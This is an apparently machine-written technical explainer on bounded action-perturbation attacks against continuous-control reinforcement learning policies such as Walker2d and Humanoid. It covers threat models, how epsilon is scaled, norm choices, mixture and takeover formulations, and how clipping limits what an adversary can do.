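# Bounded action-perturbation attacks on continuous-control policies

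## How a continuous-control policy is attacked through its actions

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make decisions by trial and error, using a numerical reward to measure success. Many of its applications involve machines, such as walking robots, robot arms and vehicles, whose motors take real-valued commands. A trained program that issues such commands is a continuous-control policy. An action-perturbation attack alters the commands on their way to the motors, each by no more than a set fraction of the motor's range, without tampering with the program or its sensors. The adversary looks for the alterations that most reduce the policy's reward. Researchers use the attack to test security and to find out how much actuator or modelling error a policy can tolerate before it fails.

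### The control loop

Walker2d, for example, is a simulated robot with a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet, joined by six hinges and confined to a vertical plane. It is part of Gymnasium, an open-source library of test environments, and is fully documented on the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page. Every 0.008 seconds of simulated time, the controlling program receives 17 numbers: the height of the torso, the angles of the torso and the joints, and nine velocities. It outputs six numbers between −1 and 1, one torque for each hinge. The simulator applies the torques, simulates the resulting motion, computes a reward and sends back the next 17 numbers.

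The state is the complete description of the situation at one moment. The observation is the part of the state that the program receives, which in Walker2d is everything except the robot's horizontal position. The action is the set of six torques. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that turns an observation into an action. Some policies are deterministic, while others output a probability distribution and draw the action from it.

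At each step, the reward in Walker2d is 1 point for staying upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus 0.001 times the sum of the squared torques. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or eight seconds, but ends early if the torso's height leaves the range from 0.8 to 2.0 metres or the torso tilts by more than one radian. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. A robot that walks at 3 metres per second receives about 4 points a step, so its return is about 4,000 over a full episode but only about 400 if it falls after 100 steps. The torque penalty can never exceed 0.006 a step, so an attacker can lower the return far more by making the robot fall than by making it waste effort.

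Training algorithms usually maximise a discounted return, which multiplies a reward *t* steps ahead by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its original value, and a reward 250 steps away for about 8 percent. In Walker2d, 250 steps last two seconds, so training with the same discount gives an adversary little reward for causing a fall that takes longer than that to develop.

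States, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there. Within an MDP one can ask what return follows if the robot takes action *a* in state *s* and then goes on under its policy π. The answer, Q(s, a), satisfies a recursive equation:

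Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, π(s′))]

Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over random outcomes. A critic is a network that learns to estimate Q, and many algorithms train one alongside the policy. An attacker can also use the critic to rank torques by their long-run consequences, including torques that look harmless when applied.

### Points of attack

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of more than sixty tasks built around the places where this loop can go wrong. A fault or an attacker can change the observation before it reaches the policy, the reward before the learning algorithm records it, the action before the machine carries it out, or the dynamics, such as the robot's mass or the floor's friction. A false reward does harm only during training, because a trained policy does not use rewards.

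An action attack works on the third of these channels, the one between the policy and the motors. The policy under attack is the victim. One step goes as follows:

1. The victim observes the true state and outputs its intended action.
2. The adversary shifts each torque by at most ε, a fraction of half the permitted range.
3. Clipping replaces any torque outside the range by the nearest bound. A torque of 0.95 that the adversary raises by 0.1 becomes 1.0.
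4. The simulator carries out the executed action, and both the next state and the reward depend on it.

At the next step the victim again observes its true state, including any effect of the last perturbation on its balance, so it can correct for the attack. An observation attack removes this ability by falsifying what the victim observes. How well the correction works depends on what the victim encountered in training. A policy trained only on undisturbed walking may have no useful response when it starts to stumble.

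### What a perturbed action stands for

Taken literally, an attack on a policy's actions is sabotage of the machine it controls. Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019) point out in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the action in an engineering system corresponds to physical actuators. Someone who compromises an actuator or the channel that carries its commands can alter what the machine does. Security researchers had studied such attacks on conventional controllers for some years before anyone tried them on learned policies.

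The other interpretations of an action perturbation do not involve an attacker. Motors wear and respond inaccurately, so the executed torque differs from the intended one. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) also treats outside events as perturbed actions. A sudden push is like someone else briefly taking over the controls, and extra body weight is like a constant force against the robot's own effort. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) applies similar reasoning to simulators. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the difference acts like an additional force at the feet, opposing the motion.

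These equivalences are only partial. Walker2d has nine velocities but six motors, and no motor acts directly on the torso's horizontal movement, vertical movement or tilt. A shove in the chest does, so a change in the joint torques can imitate some of its effects but cannot reproduce it. A change in torques also can't fully reproduce the effects of a wrong mass, which alters the unpowered parts of the motion too. A policy that withstands every action attack at some ε therefore tolerates torque errors of that size. It may plausibly tolerate pushes and wrong masses as well, but that needs a separate test. Tessler and colleagues ran such tests and found that policies trained against disturbed actions did better than ordinary ones under changed masses in most tasks, but not all.

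### Why study the worst case

Even when no attacker is expected, random noise can be a misleading test of a policy. Morimoto and Doya explain in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* that the disturbance from a modelling error can be strongly correlated, so the usual assumption of independent Gaussian noise may not hold. A robot that is heavier than its model, for example, is heavier at every step. Random shifts can push a joint one way and then the other 0.008 seconds later, so much of their effect cancels out. An adversary can keep pushing the same way for as long as that does damage, so in this respect it imitates a modelling error better than random noise does.

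An average return can also hide failures. Training for the best mean return over a range of conditions requires knowing how likely each condition is, and Pinto and colleagues object that many policies trained this way will probably still fail in a particular new environment. A worst-case test does not require these probabilities. Its ideal adversary is the best response, which lowers a fixed victim's expected return as much as the permitted perturbations allow.

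In practice nobody knows the adversary's best response. The drop in return caused by an adversary found through training or search is only a lower bound on the worst possible drop, so a weak attack can make a policy look more robust than it is. When Lee and colleagues attacked a simulated lunar lander with a small budget, random perturbations and a short-sighted attack had little effect, but an attack that planned several steps ahead lowered the return.

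A worst case is informative only when the adversary is limited to disturbances that resemble errors that could really happen. Pinto and colleagues concede that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the task, and a policy's failure against such an adversary is little evidence of its quality. A designer who prepares for the worst case may also give up performance for nothing, since that case may never occur. The seriousness of this objection depends on the size of the permitted disturbance.

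### The threat model

A threat model is a description of what the adversary can see, what it knows, what it can change and when. Lee and colleagues assume that the victim has no active defence and that the adversary can write to the victim's stream of actions, simulate ahead in the training environment, and compute gradients from the weights of the victim's network. Attacks that use this kind of inside knowledge are called "white-box". A black-box adversary has only the states, actions and rewards it can record.

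White-box access is a natural assumption when developers test their own policy, because they already have full access to it, but it is a strong assumption about an outsider. In a robustness test, more knowledge is better because it brings the adversary closer to the best response. A researcher who claims that somebody could attack a robot in the field should explain how that person obtained the weights and a simulator. An attack in the field must also be fast enough. A simulator pauses while the adversary calculates, but a real Walker2d would leave it less than eight milliseconds per step. At every step, the planning attack of Lee and colleagues had to replay all earlier actions from the start of the episode to synchronise its copy of the environment, which they acknowledge may be slow.

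Attacks also differ in what the adversary observes. In the set-up of Pinto and colleagues, both players observe the state and choose their actions simultaneously. If the victim is deterministic and the adversary has its network, the adversary can compute the intended action from the state. If the victim samples its actions at random, an adversary that observes the sampled action has an advantage over one that observes only the state, so researchers should report which one they used.

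Attacks also differ in timing. The adversary may act at every step, with a fresh limit each time, or it may have a total budget for a stretch of steps and save it for moments when the victim is off balance. Gu and colleagues' benchmark allows disturbances at every step, once per episode or at other intervals. In a variant from Tessler and colleagues, the adversary takes full control with a fixed probability at each step.

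The limit ε is odd if it is meant to describe a real attacker, because someone who controls the command channel could send torques that cause a fall. Lee and colleagues suggest that the attacker may have little energy for influencing an actuator, or may want to stay unnoticed. However, they did not measure how noticeable their perturbations were, and they left a proper metric of detectability to future work. The limit is easier to justify when it represents a tolerance, such as the largest torque error that a motor's manufacturer permits.

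The attacks above happen at test time, after training has ended and the victim's weights are fixed. Attacks that manipulate actions during training have a different aim. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who wants the learner to adopt a policy the attacker has chosen. If the learner picks an action close to the one that policy would take, the attacker leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the attacker replaces it with the worst available action, or its best estimate of that action. Every departure from the attacker's policy then seems to the learner to end badly, so that policy looks optimal.

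The substitute may lie anywhere in the action range, so ε plays no part. The attacker counts its costs in the number of steps at which it has to intervene, and it succeeds when the learner adopts the behaviour for itself. In a test-time attack the victim learns nothing. Once the adversary goes away, the nominal return, meaning the return with no attack, is back where it was. (Some defences also disturb actions during training, with the opposite purpose of producing a policy that tolerates it.)

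### Origins in robust control

Control engineers had treated disturbance as an opponent long before deep learning. In H-infinity control, a branch of control theory concerned with model error, *w* is an unknown disturbance and *z* is the error that the controller should keep small. The designer looks for a controller that, starting from rest, guarantees for every possible disturbance

∫ zᵀz dt ≤ κ² ∫ wᵀw dt

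so that the total squared error never exceeds κ² times the total squared disturbance. (The usual symbol is γ; κ keeps it apart from the discount factor.) Moving everything to one side turns the guarantee into a game, in which the controller minimises and the disturbance maximises the integral of zᵀz − κ²wᵀw. The connection with wrong models comes from the small-gain theorem. If the model's error feeds *z* back into the system as a disturbance, with an amplification below 1/κ, the loop remains stable.

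Morimoto and Doya (2005) brought this game into reinforcement learning. Their system has an actor that chooses the control, a "disturber" that chooses the disturbance, and a critic that serves both. The learner's reward includes a bonus of κ²wᵀw for withstanding the disturbance, which penalizes the disturber for large disturbances. In the earlier conference version, they trained a controller to swing up a pendulum of 1 kilogram with a friction coefficient of 0.01. It still succeeded at 3 kilograms and a coefficient of 0.3, where an ordinary learned controller failed, but the ordinary controller needed fewer swings on the original pendulum. The disturbance had no fixed limit in this work. Later work introduced that limit, epsilon.

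Pinto and colleagues moved the idea to neural networks and simulated bodies in 2017. Their adversary is a second policy whose reward is the negative of the first policy's. It applies forces of limited size to chosen points on the body, such as both feet of the walker or the single foot of a hopping robot. The two policies train in alternation, each against a frozen copy of the other. Pinto and colleagues also considered giving the adversary the same controls as the robot, but they called this option naive. They preferred an adversary that could exploit knowledge of the robot's weak points and act on the body in ways the robot could not.

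Two 2019 papers took up the naive option. Tessler and colleagues mixed the adversary's action into the policy's own and trained policies to cope with the mixture. This was attractive in practice because a single number sets the adversary's strength, and nobody has to list masses, friction values or points of contact. Lee and colleagues computed bounded perturbations to the actions of an already trained policy, in one of the first attacks on deep reinforcement learning to target actions directly. Besides their own two methods, their survey lists five earlier ones that attack observations and only one, by Tessler and colleagues, that disturbs actions.

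### The test tasks

Nearly all the experiments use the same few simulated machines.

| Task | Machine | Commands | What the reward pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | one leg, in a vertical plane | 3 torques, −1 to 1 | staying up, moving forward, small torques |
| Walker2d | two legs, in a vertical plane | 6 torques, −1 to 1 | staying up, moving forward, small torques |
| HalfCheetah | two-legged runner, in a vertical plane | 6 torques, −1 to 1 | moving forward, small torques |
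| Ant | four legs, in three dimensions | 8 torques, −1 to 1 | mainly moving forward |
| Humanoid | human-like body, in three dimensions | 17 torques, −0.4 to 0.4 | staying up, moving forward, small torques, light contacts |
| Lunar Lander (continuous version) | spacecraft with main and side engines | 2 engine commands, −1 to 1 | a slow, level approach, a safe landing, little fuel |

What counts as damage depends on the reward, which differs more between these tasks than their similar descriptions suggest. An episode of HalfCheetah never ends early, according to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page, so an adversary cannot end it by knocking the robot over and has to slow the robot down or drive it backwards. Backward motion earns negative reward, so the return can drop below zero. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page gives a bonus of 5 points for every step upright and 1.25 points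 per metre per second of speed. A humanoid that an attack stops but does not knock over would still collect close to 5,000 points in 1,000 steps, so the return alone could make it look as if the policy had resisted the attack.

In Lunar Lander, an attack can lower the reward without crashing the craft. The Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* page lists 100 points for a safe landing, minus 100 for a crash, and a penalty of 0.3 points for each frame in which the main engine fires. In an episode that Lee and colleagues illustrate, the craft touched down, but the attack then lifted it off again and kept it hovering and burning fuel until time ran out.

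Returns also cannot be compared across versions of a task. Up to version 4, Walker2d had a friction coefficient of 1.9 on the left foot and 0.9 on the right, while version 5 uses 1.9 on both. A bug in version 4 of Humanoid kept the contact penalty at zero. Interpreting a loss of 500 points therefore requires knowing the task, its version and the victim's nominal return.

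## Specifying the perturbation: scale, norm and formula

A robot's motors can differ in strength, so a limit on the adversary should mean the same for a strong motor as for a weak one. Measuring each shift against the motor's own range achieves this. For motor *i*, which accepts commands from lowᵢ to highᵢ, the executed action is

executedᵢ = clip(aᵢ + ε · ((highᵢ − lowᵢ)/2) · δᵢ, lowᵢ, highᵢ), with −1 ≤ δᵢ ≤ 1

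The victim's intended command is aᵢ. The adversary chooses δᵢ, which is −1 for the largest permitted decrease, +1 for the largest increase and 0 for no change. Multiplying by half the motor's range, (highᵢ − lowᵢ)/2, converts δᵢ into the motor's units. The tester sets the scale ε in advance and uses the same value for every motor and step. Clipping keeps the perturbed command within the motor's range.

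The motors of the simulated humanoid accept torques from −0.4 to 0.4, so half the range is 0.4. With ε = 0.1, the adversary can shift each torque by up to 0.04. If the victim intends 0.30 and the adversary chooses δ = −0.5, the motor receives 0.28. If the victim intends 0.38 and the adversary chooses δ = 1, the sum is 0.42, but the motor receives its maximum of 0.40. The range does not have to be symmetrical; a throttle that runs from 0 to 1 has a half range of 0.5, so ε = 0.1 allows a shift of up to 0.05.

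Even ε = 1 does not give the adversary full control. The adversary can push a command from the middle of the range to either end, but if the victim outputs the maximum, the executed action is still at least the midpoint. Full control requires ε = 2, which is enough to move a command from one end of the range to the other.

### The units of epsilon

Researchers often report ε as a bare number, which could also be a fraction of the full range or a shift in the raw units of the environment. The same ε = 0.1 then allows different shifts:

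| Meaning of ε = 0.1 | Range −1 to 1 | Range −0.4 to 0.4 | Range 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of half the range | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Fraction of the full range | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| Raw units | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

On the humanoid, a raw shift of 0.1 is a quarter of the half range, 2.5 times what the formula above allows. This discrepancy doesn't appear in most of the standard tasks, because their actions range from −1 to 1, so the half range is 1 and the raw shift equals the fraction. Someone who applies the same raw ε to Walker2d and Humanoid therefore tests the humanoid much more severely, and could wrongly conclude that its policy is less robust. A fraction of the full range can be converted to the half-range convention by doubling it, and a raw shift by dividing it by half the range.

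The definition of the action space is the first thing to check in a paper, and it may be in an appendix. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) give only the limit ε in their main definition and report tuning it between 0.1 and 0.3. A note to the appendix table of ε values states that they normalised every action space to the range from −1 to 1. Their ε is therefore a fraction of the half range: 0.15 for Ant, 0.2 for Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and BipedalWalker, and 0.3 for Lunar Lander.

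*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) also gives the limits that determine the perturbation's size in an appendix. The main text multiplies the adversary's action by a strength parameter α. The appendix limits the victim's action to between −1 and 1 and the adversary's to between −0.25 and 0.25. The three robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant) take torques from −1 to 1, so the shift corresponds to ε = 0.25.

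If the paper's text leaves the perturbation's units unclear, the code should settle the question. Training code often has the policy output actions from −1 to 1, then rescales them to the machine's range. If the code adds the perturbation before rescaling, the perturbation is a fraction of half the range. If it adds the perturbation afterwards, the perturbation is in raw units, unless the code has already multiplied it by the range.

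### One limit per motor or one for all

The condition −1 ≤ δᵢ ≤ 1 limits each motor's shift separately. It is called an ℓ∞ bound because the ℓ∞ norm of a vector is its largest absolute coordinate. A limit on the whole vector of shifts usually applies to its ℓ2 norm, the ordinary length (the square root of the sum of the squares), or its ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. Lee and colleagues formulated their attack for a general norm and ran it with ℓ1 and ℓ2.

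If a perturbation shifts all *d* motors by the limit ε, its ℓ2 length is ε√d and its ℓ1 length is εd. With ε = 0.1, these lengths are 0.245 and 0.6 for Walker2d's six motors, and 0.41 and 1.7 for the humanoid's 17, as fractions of the half range. An ℓ2 limit of 0.245 on Walker2d would permit every shift that ε = 0.1 permits, but also a shift of 0.245 in a single torque with the other five unchanged. An ℓ2 limit of 0.1 allows only about 0.04 per motor when the adversary spreads it evenly over six. Attacks with the same numerical limit therefore differ in strength under the two norms, and the difference grows with the number of motors.

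The norm also determines the form of the best attack. Suppose that small shifts in Hopper's three torques cost it 300 points of return per unit at the first joint, 400 at the second and nothing at the third. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, the adversary shifts both sensitive torques by 0.1, and the loss is 70 points. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.1, it does best to shift them in proportion to their sensitivity, by 0.06 and 0.08, for a loss of 50. With an ℓ1 limit of 0.1, it should spend everything on the second joint, for a loss of 40. This is why Lee and colleagues describe their ℓ1 attacks as sparser than their ℓ2 attacks. (The calculation assumes that the loss grows in proportion to the shift, which is realistic only for small shifts.)

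For a tolerance test, the ℓ∞ bound is usually right. If a manufacturer guarantees each motor's torque to within 5 percent of its half range, an error in the left knee does not reduce the error allowed in the right knee, and all six motors may be off by the full 5 percent at once. An ℓ2 or ℓ1 bound with the same radius would exclude that case without any physical reason.

A bound on the whole vector suits an adversary whose total resources are limited, such as Lee and colleagues' attacker with little energy. An ℓ2 bound fits an energy limit because energy use often grows with the square of the perturbation. In the windings of an electric motor, for example, heat rises with the square of the current. An ℓ1 bound fits a resource, such as fuel, that the adversary uses up in direct proportion to the perturbation.

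A shared budget also helps reveal the machine's weak points, because the adversary has to choose how to divide it. Under ℓ2 limits, Lee and colleagues' planning attack on the lunar lander allocated more to the vertical engine command than to the sideways one in all but one of the episodes they plotted. With an ℓ∞ bound, the adversary can shift both commands by the maximum amount at once, so the sizes of the shifts reveal less about which engine matters.

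The norm also matters when comparing budgets between papers. Engine commands in Lunar Lander range from −1 to 1, and Lee and colleagues gave their short-sighted attack a budget of 0.3 to 1.0 per step. At 0.6, which they class as low, the ℓ2 version could shift one command by 0.6 or both by 0.42, while the ℓ1 version could shift one by 0.6 or both by 0.3. Nie and colleagues' adversary can always shift both commands by 0.3 on this task, but neither by more. A budget that seems low in one paper can therefore allow larger shifts than another paper permits.

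Some researchers also measure the adversary's effort over time. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes a training method whose objective is the victim's accumulated cost divided by the accumulated squared norm of the disturbance. The idea is close to the H-infinity guarantee of control theory. The ratio penalizes the adversary for large disturbances but does not cap the disturbance to any single motor at any single step, so it cannot be converted into an ε.

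### Adding without a clip

Nie and colleagues call their formulation the action-adversarial Markov decision process. The executed action is

executed = a + δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Nie and colleagues use δ for the shift itself, while in the formula at the start of this section δ is the fraction of the allowance that the adversary uses. Apart from the notation, the two formulas agree as long as the sum stays between −1 and 1. Their formula has no clip, so the effect of a command outside that range, such as 1.1, depends on the environment. Anyone repeating the experiment needs to know how the environment handles such commands.

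Vinitsky and colleagues clip the victim's and the adversary's actions separately but deliberately leave their sum unclipped, so a command can reach 1.25. They argue that if the sum were clipped, the victim could cancel the adversary by keeping its own action at the bound.

Nie and colleagues' adversary chooses δ from the state alone. When the victim samples its actions at random, this adversary is at a disadvantage to one that sees the sampled action, because it can at best minimise the average return over the possible actions.

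### Mixing the two actions

Tessler and colleagues defined two alternatives. In the noisy action robust Markov decision process, or NR-MDP, the adversary chooses a complete action *b* from the permitted range, and the machine executes a weighted average:

executed = (1 − α) · a + α · b

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and Tessler and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.2. A weighted average of two numbers lies between them, so if both actions are inside the range, the mixture is too and needs no clipping. For actions with several coordinates, this requires a convex action set, meaning one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Tessler and colleagues include this condition in their definition, and a separate range for each motor satisfies it.

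The mixture weight α and the additive bound ε limit the perturbation differently. If actions range from −1 to 1 and α and ε are both 0.1, each attack can shift a victim's command of 0 by at most 0.1. When the command is 1, the mixture can lower it to 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−1) = 0.8, while the additive attack can lower it only to 0.9.

The difference arises because the mixture shifts the command by α(b − a), which depends on the distance between the two actions. With α = 0.1, it can lower a command of 0.5 by 0.15 but raise it by only 0.05. In general, it can reach commands from (1 − α)a − α to (1 − α)a + α. An additive attack with ε = α would have the same range if the victim's commands were first multiplied by 1 − α. An NR-MDP adversary with α = 0.1 therefore reduces every motor command by 10 percent and then shifts the result by up to 0.1.

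No single conversion factor makes the two attacks equivalent. An additive attack with ε = 2α can produce every command that the mixture can, because the mixture never shifts a command by more than 2α. But it can produce many that the mixture cannot. If the victim commands 0.95, a mixture with α = 0.1 can raise the command only to 0.955, whereas an additive attack with ε = 0.2 can raise it to the upper bound of 1. The difference matters most for victims that often command nearly full torque.

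The name NR-MDP does not identify the formula. Tessler and colleagues describe the NR-MDP in words as an adversary adding bounded perturbations, but their equation is the mixture. Vinitsky and colleagues say that they use the NR-MDP, but they add α times the adversary's action to the victim's full action. With α = 0.25, a victim's action of 1 and an adversary's action of −1, the sum is 0.75 and the mixture is 0.5.

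### Taking over at random

In Tessler and colleagues' other model, the probabilistic action robust Markov decision process (PR-MDP), the adversary's action replaces the victim's with probability α. The adversary's action may lie anywhere in the action range, so α limits how often the adversary intervenes but not how much its action can differ from the victim's.

If the victim chooses 1, the adversary chooses −1 and α is 0.1, the average command is 0.8 in both the NR-MDP and the PR-MDP. But the NR-MDP delivers 0.8 at every step, while the PR-MDP usually delivers 1 and delivers −1 at about one step in ten. A robot may cope with slightly weak motors but stumble when a command is reversed as its foot lands, or it may cope with occasional reversals but not with constant weakness. A policy's result in one model is therefore a poor guide to its result in the other.

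Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, express the takeover as a limit on the distance between two policies, for a finite number of states and actions. The adversary takes over with probability ρ, so the policy that runs assigns each action (1 − ρ) times the victim's probability plus ρ times the adversary's. Its total variation distance from the victim's policy, which is the largest difference in the probability the two assign to any set of actions, is therefore at most ρ. Like α, ρ is a probability and cannot be converted into a torque.

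Liu and colleagues list actuator noise, a limited power range and actuator failures as physical causes of such errors. An intermittent failure fits the model best, because actuator noise is usually small and present all the time, and a limited power range affects every large command rather than a random tenth of all commands.

How well a takeover imitates a sudden push depends on the length of a step. In Walker2d, with steps of 0.008 seconds and α = 0.1, a takeover has only a one-in-ten chance of continuing into the next step. A push lasting a tenth of a second would need about 12 takeovers in a row, which practically never happens at this α. To imitate pushes, a tester could let each takeover last several steps, but should report this as a different model.

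### Strength that varies

All the definitions so far keep the adversary's strength constant. Nie and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, since real disturbances may vary in strength during an episode, and Tessler and colleagues mention that α could depend on the state. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024), the training algorithm keeps adjusting the coefficient ε. It measures the Euclidean distance between the victim's and the adversary's actions, keeps a moving average of it, and weakens the attack when the two actions are close. Because this ε has no single value to convert, comparing the attack with a fixed-ε attack requires a record of the shifts the adversary actually made.

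The table below gives the commands that each formulation can produce from an intended command *a* when the range is −1 to 1.

| Formulation | Parameter | Reachable commands | Natural interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, with clip | ε, the largest shift per motor | a − ε to a + ε, cut off at −1 and 1 | Independent errors of limited size in each motor |
| Additive, no clip in the formula (Nie and colleagues) | ε, the largest shift per motor | a − ε to a + ε | The same errors, with the environment deciding what happens beyond the bounds |
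| Additive, each action clipped separately (Vinitsky and colleagues) | Adversary's limit, 0.25 | a − 0.25 to a + 0.25, so up to 1.25 in size | An extra force at the joints that the victim cannot cancel by saturating its motors |
| Additive, ℓ2 or ℓ1 limit (Lee and colleagues) | b, the budget per step | All action vectors within distance b of the intended one | A budget of energy or effort shared by all motors |
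| NR-MDP mixture (Tessler and colleagues) | α, the adversary's weight | (1 − α)a − α to (1 − α)a + α | Weakened motors combined with a persistent disturbing force |
| PR-MDP takeover (Tessler and colleagues) | α, the probability of a takeover | a with probability 1 − α, otherwise anything from −1 to 1 | Intermittent failure or brief loss of control |

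## How clipping changes what the attacker can do

A motor already running at full torque cannot deliver more, so an adversary can weaken it but not strengthen it. In units where every command runs from −1 to 1, an intended action *a* and a limit ε allow the adversary to reach any executed action in the interval

[max(−1, a − ε), min(1, a + ε)]

Before clipping, the perturbed command can be anything from a − ε to a + ε. Clipping never reverses the order of two numbers, so the executed action ranges from the clipped value of a − ε to the clipped value of a + ε. With a = 0.95, ε = 0.2 and an upper bound of 1, the perturbed command ranges from 0.75 to 1.15, but the executed action ranges only from 0.75 to 1. The adversary can therefore lower the action by 0.2 but raise it by only 0.05. At a = 1, it can only lower the action. Clipping makes no difference when a is at least ε from both bounds.

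If all six of Walker2d's torques are at a bound and ε is 0.2, the adversary can reduce any of them to 80 percent of full strength but cannot reverse them. A shift of the same size would reverse a torque of 0.1, turning it into −0.1.

Clipping also makes random noise reduce the average magnitude of commands at the bounds, although the same noise averages to zero in the middle of the range. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, one of the simpler attacks adds a uniformly random shift between −ε and ε, and another adds either −ε or ε at random. For a command of 1, the upper bound, clipping removes the upward shifts. At ε = 0.2, the average executed command is then 0.95 under the first attack and 0.9 under the second.

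### Why the order of clipping matters

The interval above assumes that the intended action is already within the range before the adversary shifts it, but a neural network's raw output can fall outside the range. Suppose the raw output is 3.0 and ε is 0.2. If the code clips the output first, the intended action is 1 and the adversary can lower it to 0.8. If the code adds the shift first, the lowest possible sum is 2.8, which the final clip reduces to 1, so the adversary has no effect. The same is true for any ε up to 2.0.

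The resulting score does not measure how well the robot walks. Replacing every output of 1 with 3 and every −1 with −3 would not change a policy's unattacked behaviour, but most attacks could no longer change those commands.

How often this happens depends on how the policy produces its commands. Many policies trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, draw each command from a Gaussian distribution, which has no bounds, and leave the clipping to the environment. If the mean is at the upper limit of 1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, half of the draws exceed 1 and a quarter exceed 1.2. If the commands aren't clipped before the attack, an inward push of 0.2 has no effect on draws above 1.2 and loses part of its effect on those between 1 and 1.2.

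Training can also move the mean itself outside the range. When full torque, a command of 1, is best, a mean of 1 leaves half the draws below it. With a mean of 3, clipping makes the executed command 1 almost every time, which removes the harmful randomness. Testers often switch off the random draw and use the mean as the command, but a mean of 3 is still outside the range.

A narrow range makes overshoot more common. About 32 percent of draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 fall outside a range of −1 to 1. If the code sends these draws unscaled to the humanoid, whose torques are limited to ±0.4, about 69 percent fall outside.

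Other policies pass their output through the function tanh, which maps every real number into the interval between −1 and 1. Soft actor-critic (SAC), another common algorithm, usually applies tanh to its Gaussian draws. The resulting command is already within bounds, so clipping it before the attack changes nothing. Adding the perturbation before the tanh is a mistake, because the function can shrink it. For example, tanh turns a network value of 3 into a command of 0.995. Subtracting 0.2 after the tanh lowers the command to 0.795, but subtracting it before gives tanh(2.8) = 0.993, a change of only about 0.002. To reach 0.795 by changing the network value, the adversary would have to subtract about 1.9.

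A comparison between a clipped Gaussian policy and a tanh-squashed one can therefore be misleading even with the same ε and attack code. If the code does not clip the raw outputs before perturbing them, only the Gaussian policy can benefit from overshoot.

Averaging the two players' actions, as Tessler and colleagues do, solves the problem only if the code clips the victim's output first. If the raw output is 3, the adversary's action is −1 and α = 0.1, the weighted average is 2.6. The machine then executes 1, as it would have without the adversary.

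### A worked example

A system with one state variable and one motor is simple enough to calculate the effect exactly:

x′ = 1.2x + u, with |u| ≤ 1

Here x is the distance from a target, x′ is the distance one step later and u is the executed command. Without control, the distance grows by 20 percent a step. At x = 5 that growth is 1, which a command of −1 cancels, so the controller can hold the system whenever |x| ≤ 5. From x = 5.1, the distance grows to 5.12, then to 5.144, and so on without limit, even under the strongest command, −1.

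Suppose an adversary can shift the command by up to 0.2 after the intended action is clipped. When x is positive, the strongest inward command is −1, and the adversary can raise it to −0.8. The controller can then stop x from growing only if 0.2x is at most 0.8, so the limit falls to |x| ≤ 4. For a perturbation bound ε up to 1, the limit is |x| ≤ 5(1 − ε). At ε = 1, the adversary can cancel the strongest command, and any distance from the target grows.

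If the controller may instead output −1.2 before the shift, the perturbed command lies between −1.4 and −1.0, and the final clip makes it −1 in every case. The limit returns to 5. Starting from x = 4.5, the three cases develop as follows:

| Step | No attack | Attack, output clipped first | Attack, output of −1.2 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 4.40 | 4.60 | 4.40 |
| 2 | 4.28 | 4.72 | 4.28 |
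| 3 | 4.14 | 4.86 | 4.14 |
| 4 | 3.96 | 5.04 | 3.96 |

By the fourth step the system in the middle column has passed 5, so the controller cannot bring it back even if the attack stops. But overshoot protects only commands at the bounds. Near the target, where the controller needs moderate commands, the adversary can keep the system 0.2 away from zero in both set-ups.

An output of −1.2 protects the machine only if the disturbance enters before the torque is limited. If an intruder alters messages to a motor drive that accepts a request of −1.2 and then limits its own torque, the overshoot does protect the machine. But if ε represents an error in the torque that the motor delivers, a request of −1.2 produces full torque and the error then reduces its magnitude to 0.8. The safer default is to clip the output before adding the disturbance. A tester who does otherwise should show that the real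 command channel carries values outside the range.

This also narrows Vinitsky and colleagues' objection to clipping the sum. When the victim's intended action is exactly 1, clipping cancels outward pushes, but inward pushes still take full effect.

### Policies that mostly use the extremes

Saturation matters because many policies use full torque much of the time. Control engineers call a controller that switches between the two extremes "bang-bang". In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) replaced the usual Gaussian output with one that could choose only the minimum or maximum of each command. They tested four learning algorithms, including PPO and SAC, on simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a different collection from Gymnasium's. The restricted policies generally performed about as well as the ordinary ones.

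Seyde and colleagues also recorded the commands of ordinary Gaussian policies over 1,000 steps. These policies consistently used extreme commands, particularly in the walker, quadruped and finger-spinning tasks. A policy controlling a pole on a cart used extreme commands to swing the pole up and commands near zero to balance it. The researchers then trained bang-bang policies to imitate the Gaussian ones, and the copies did well on every task tested except the humanoid.

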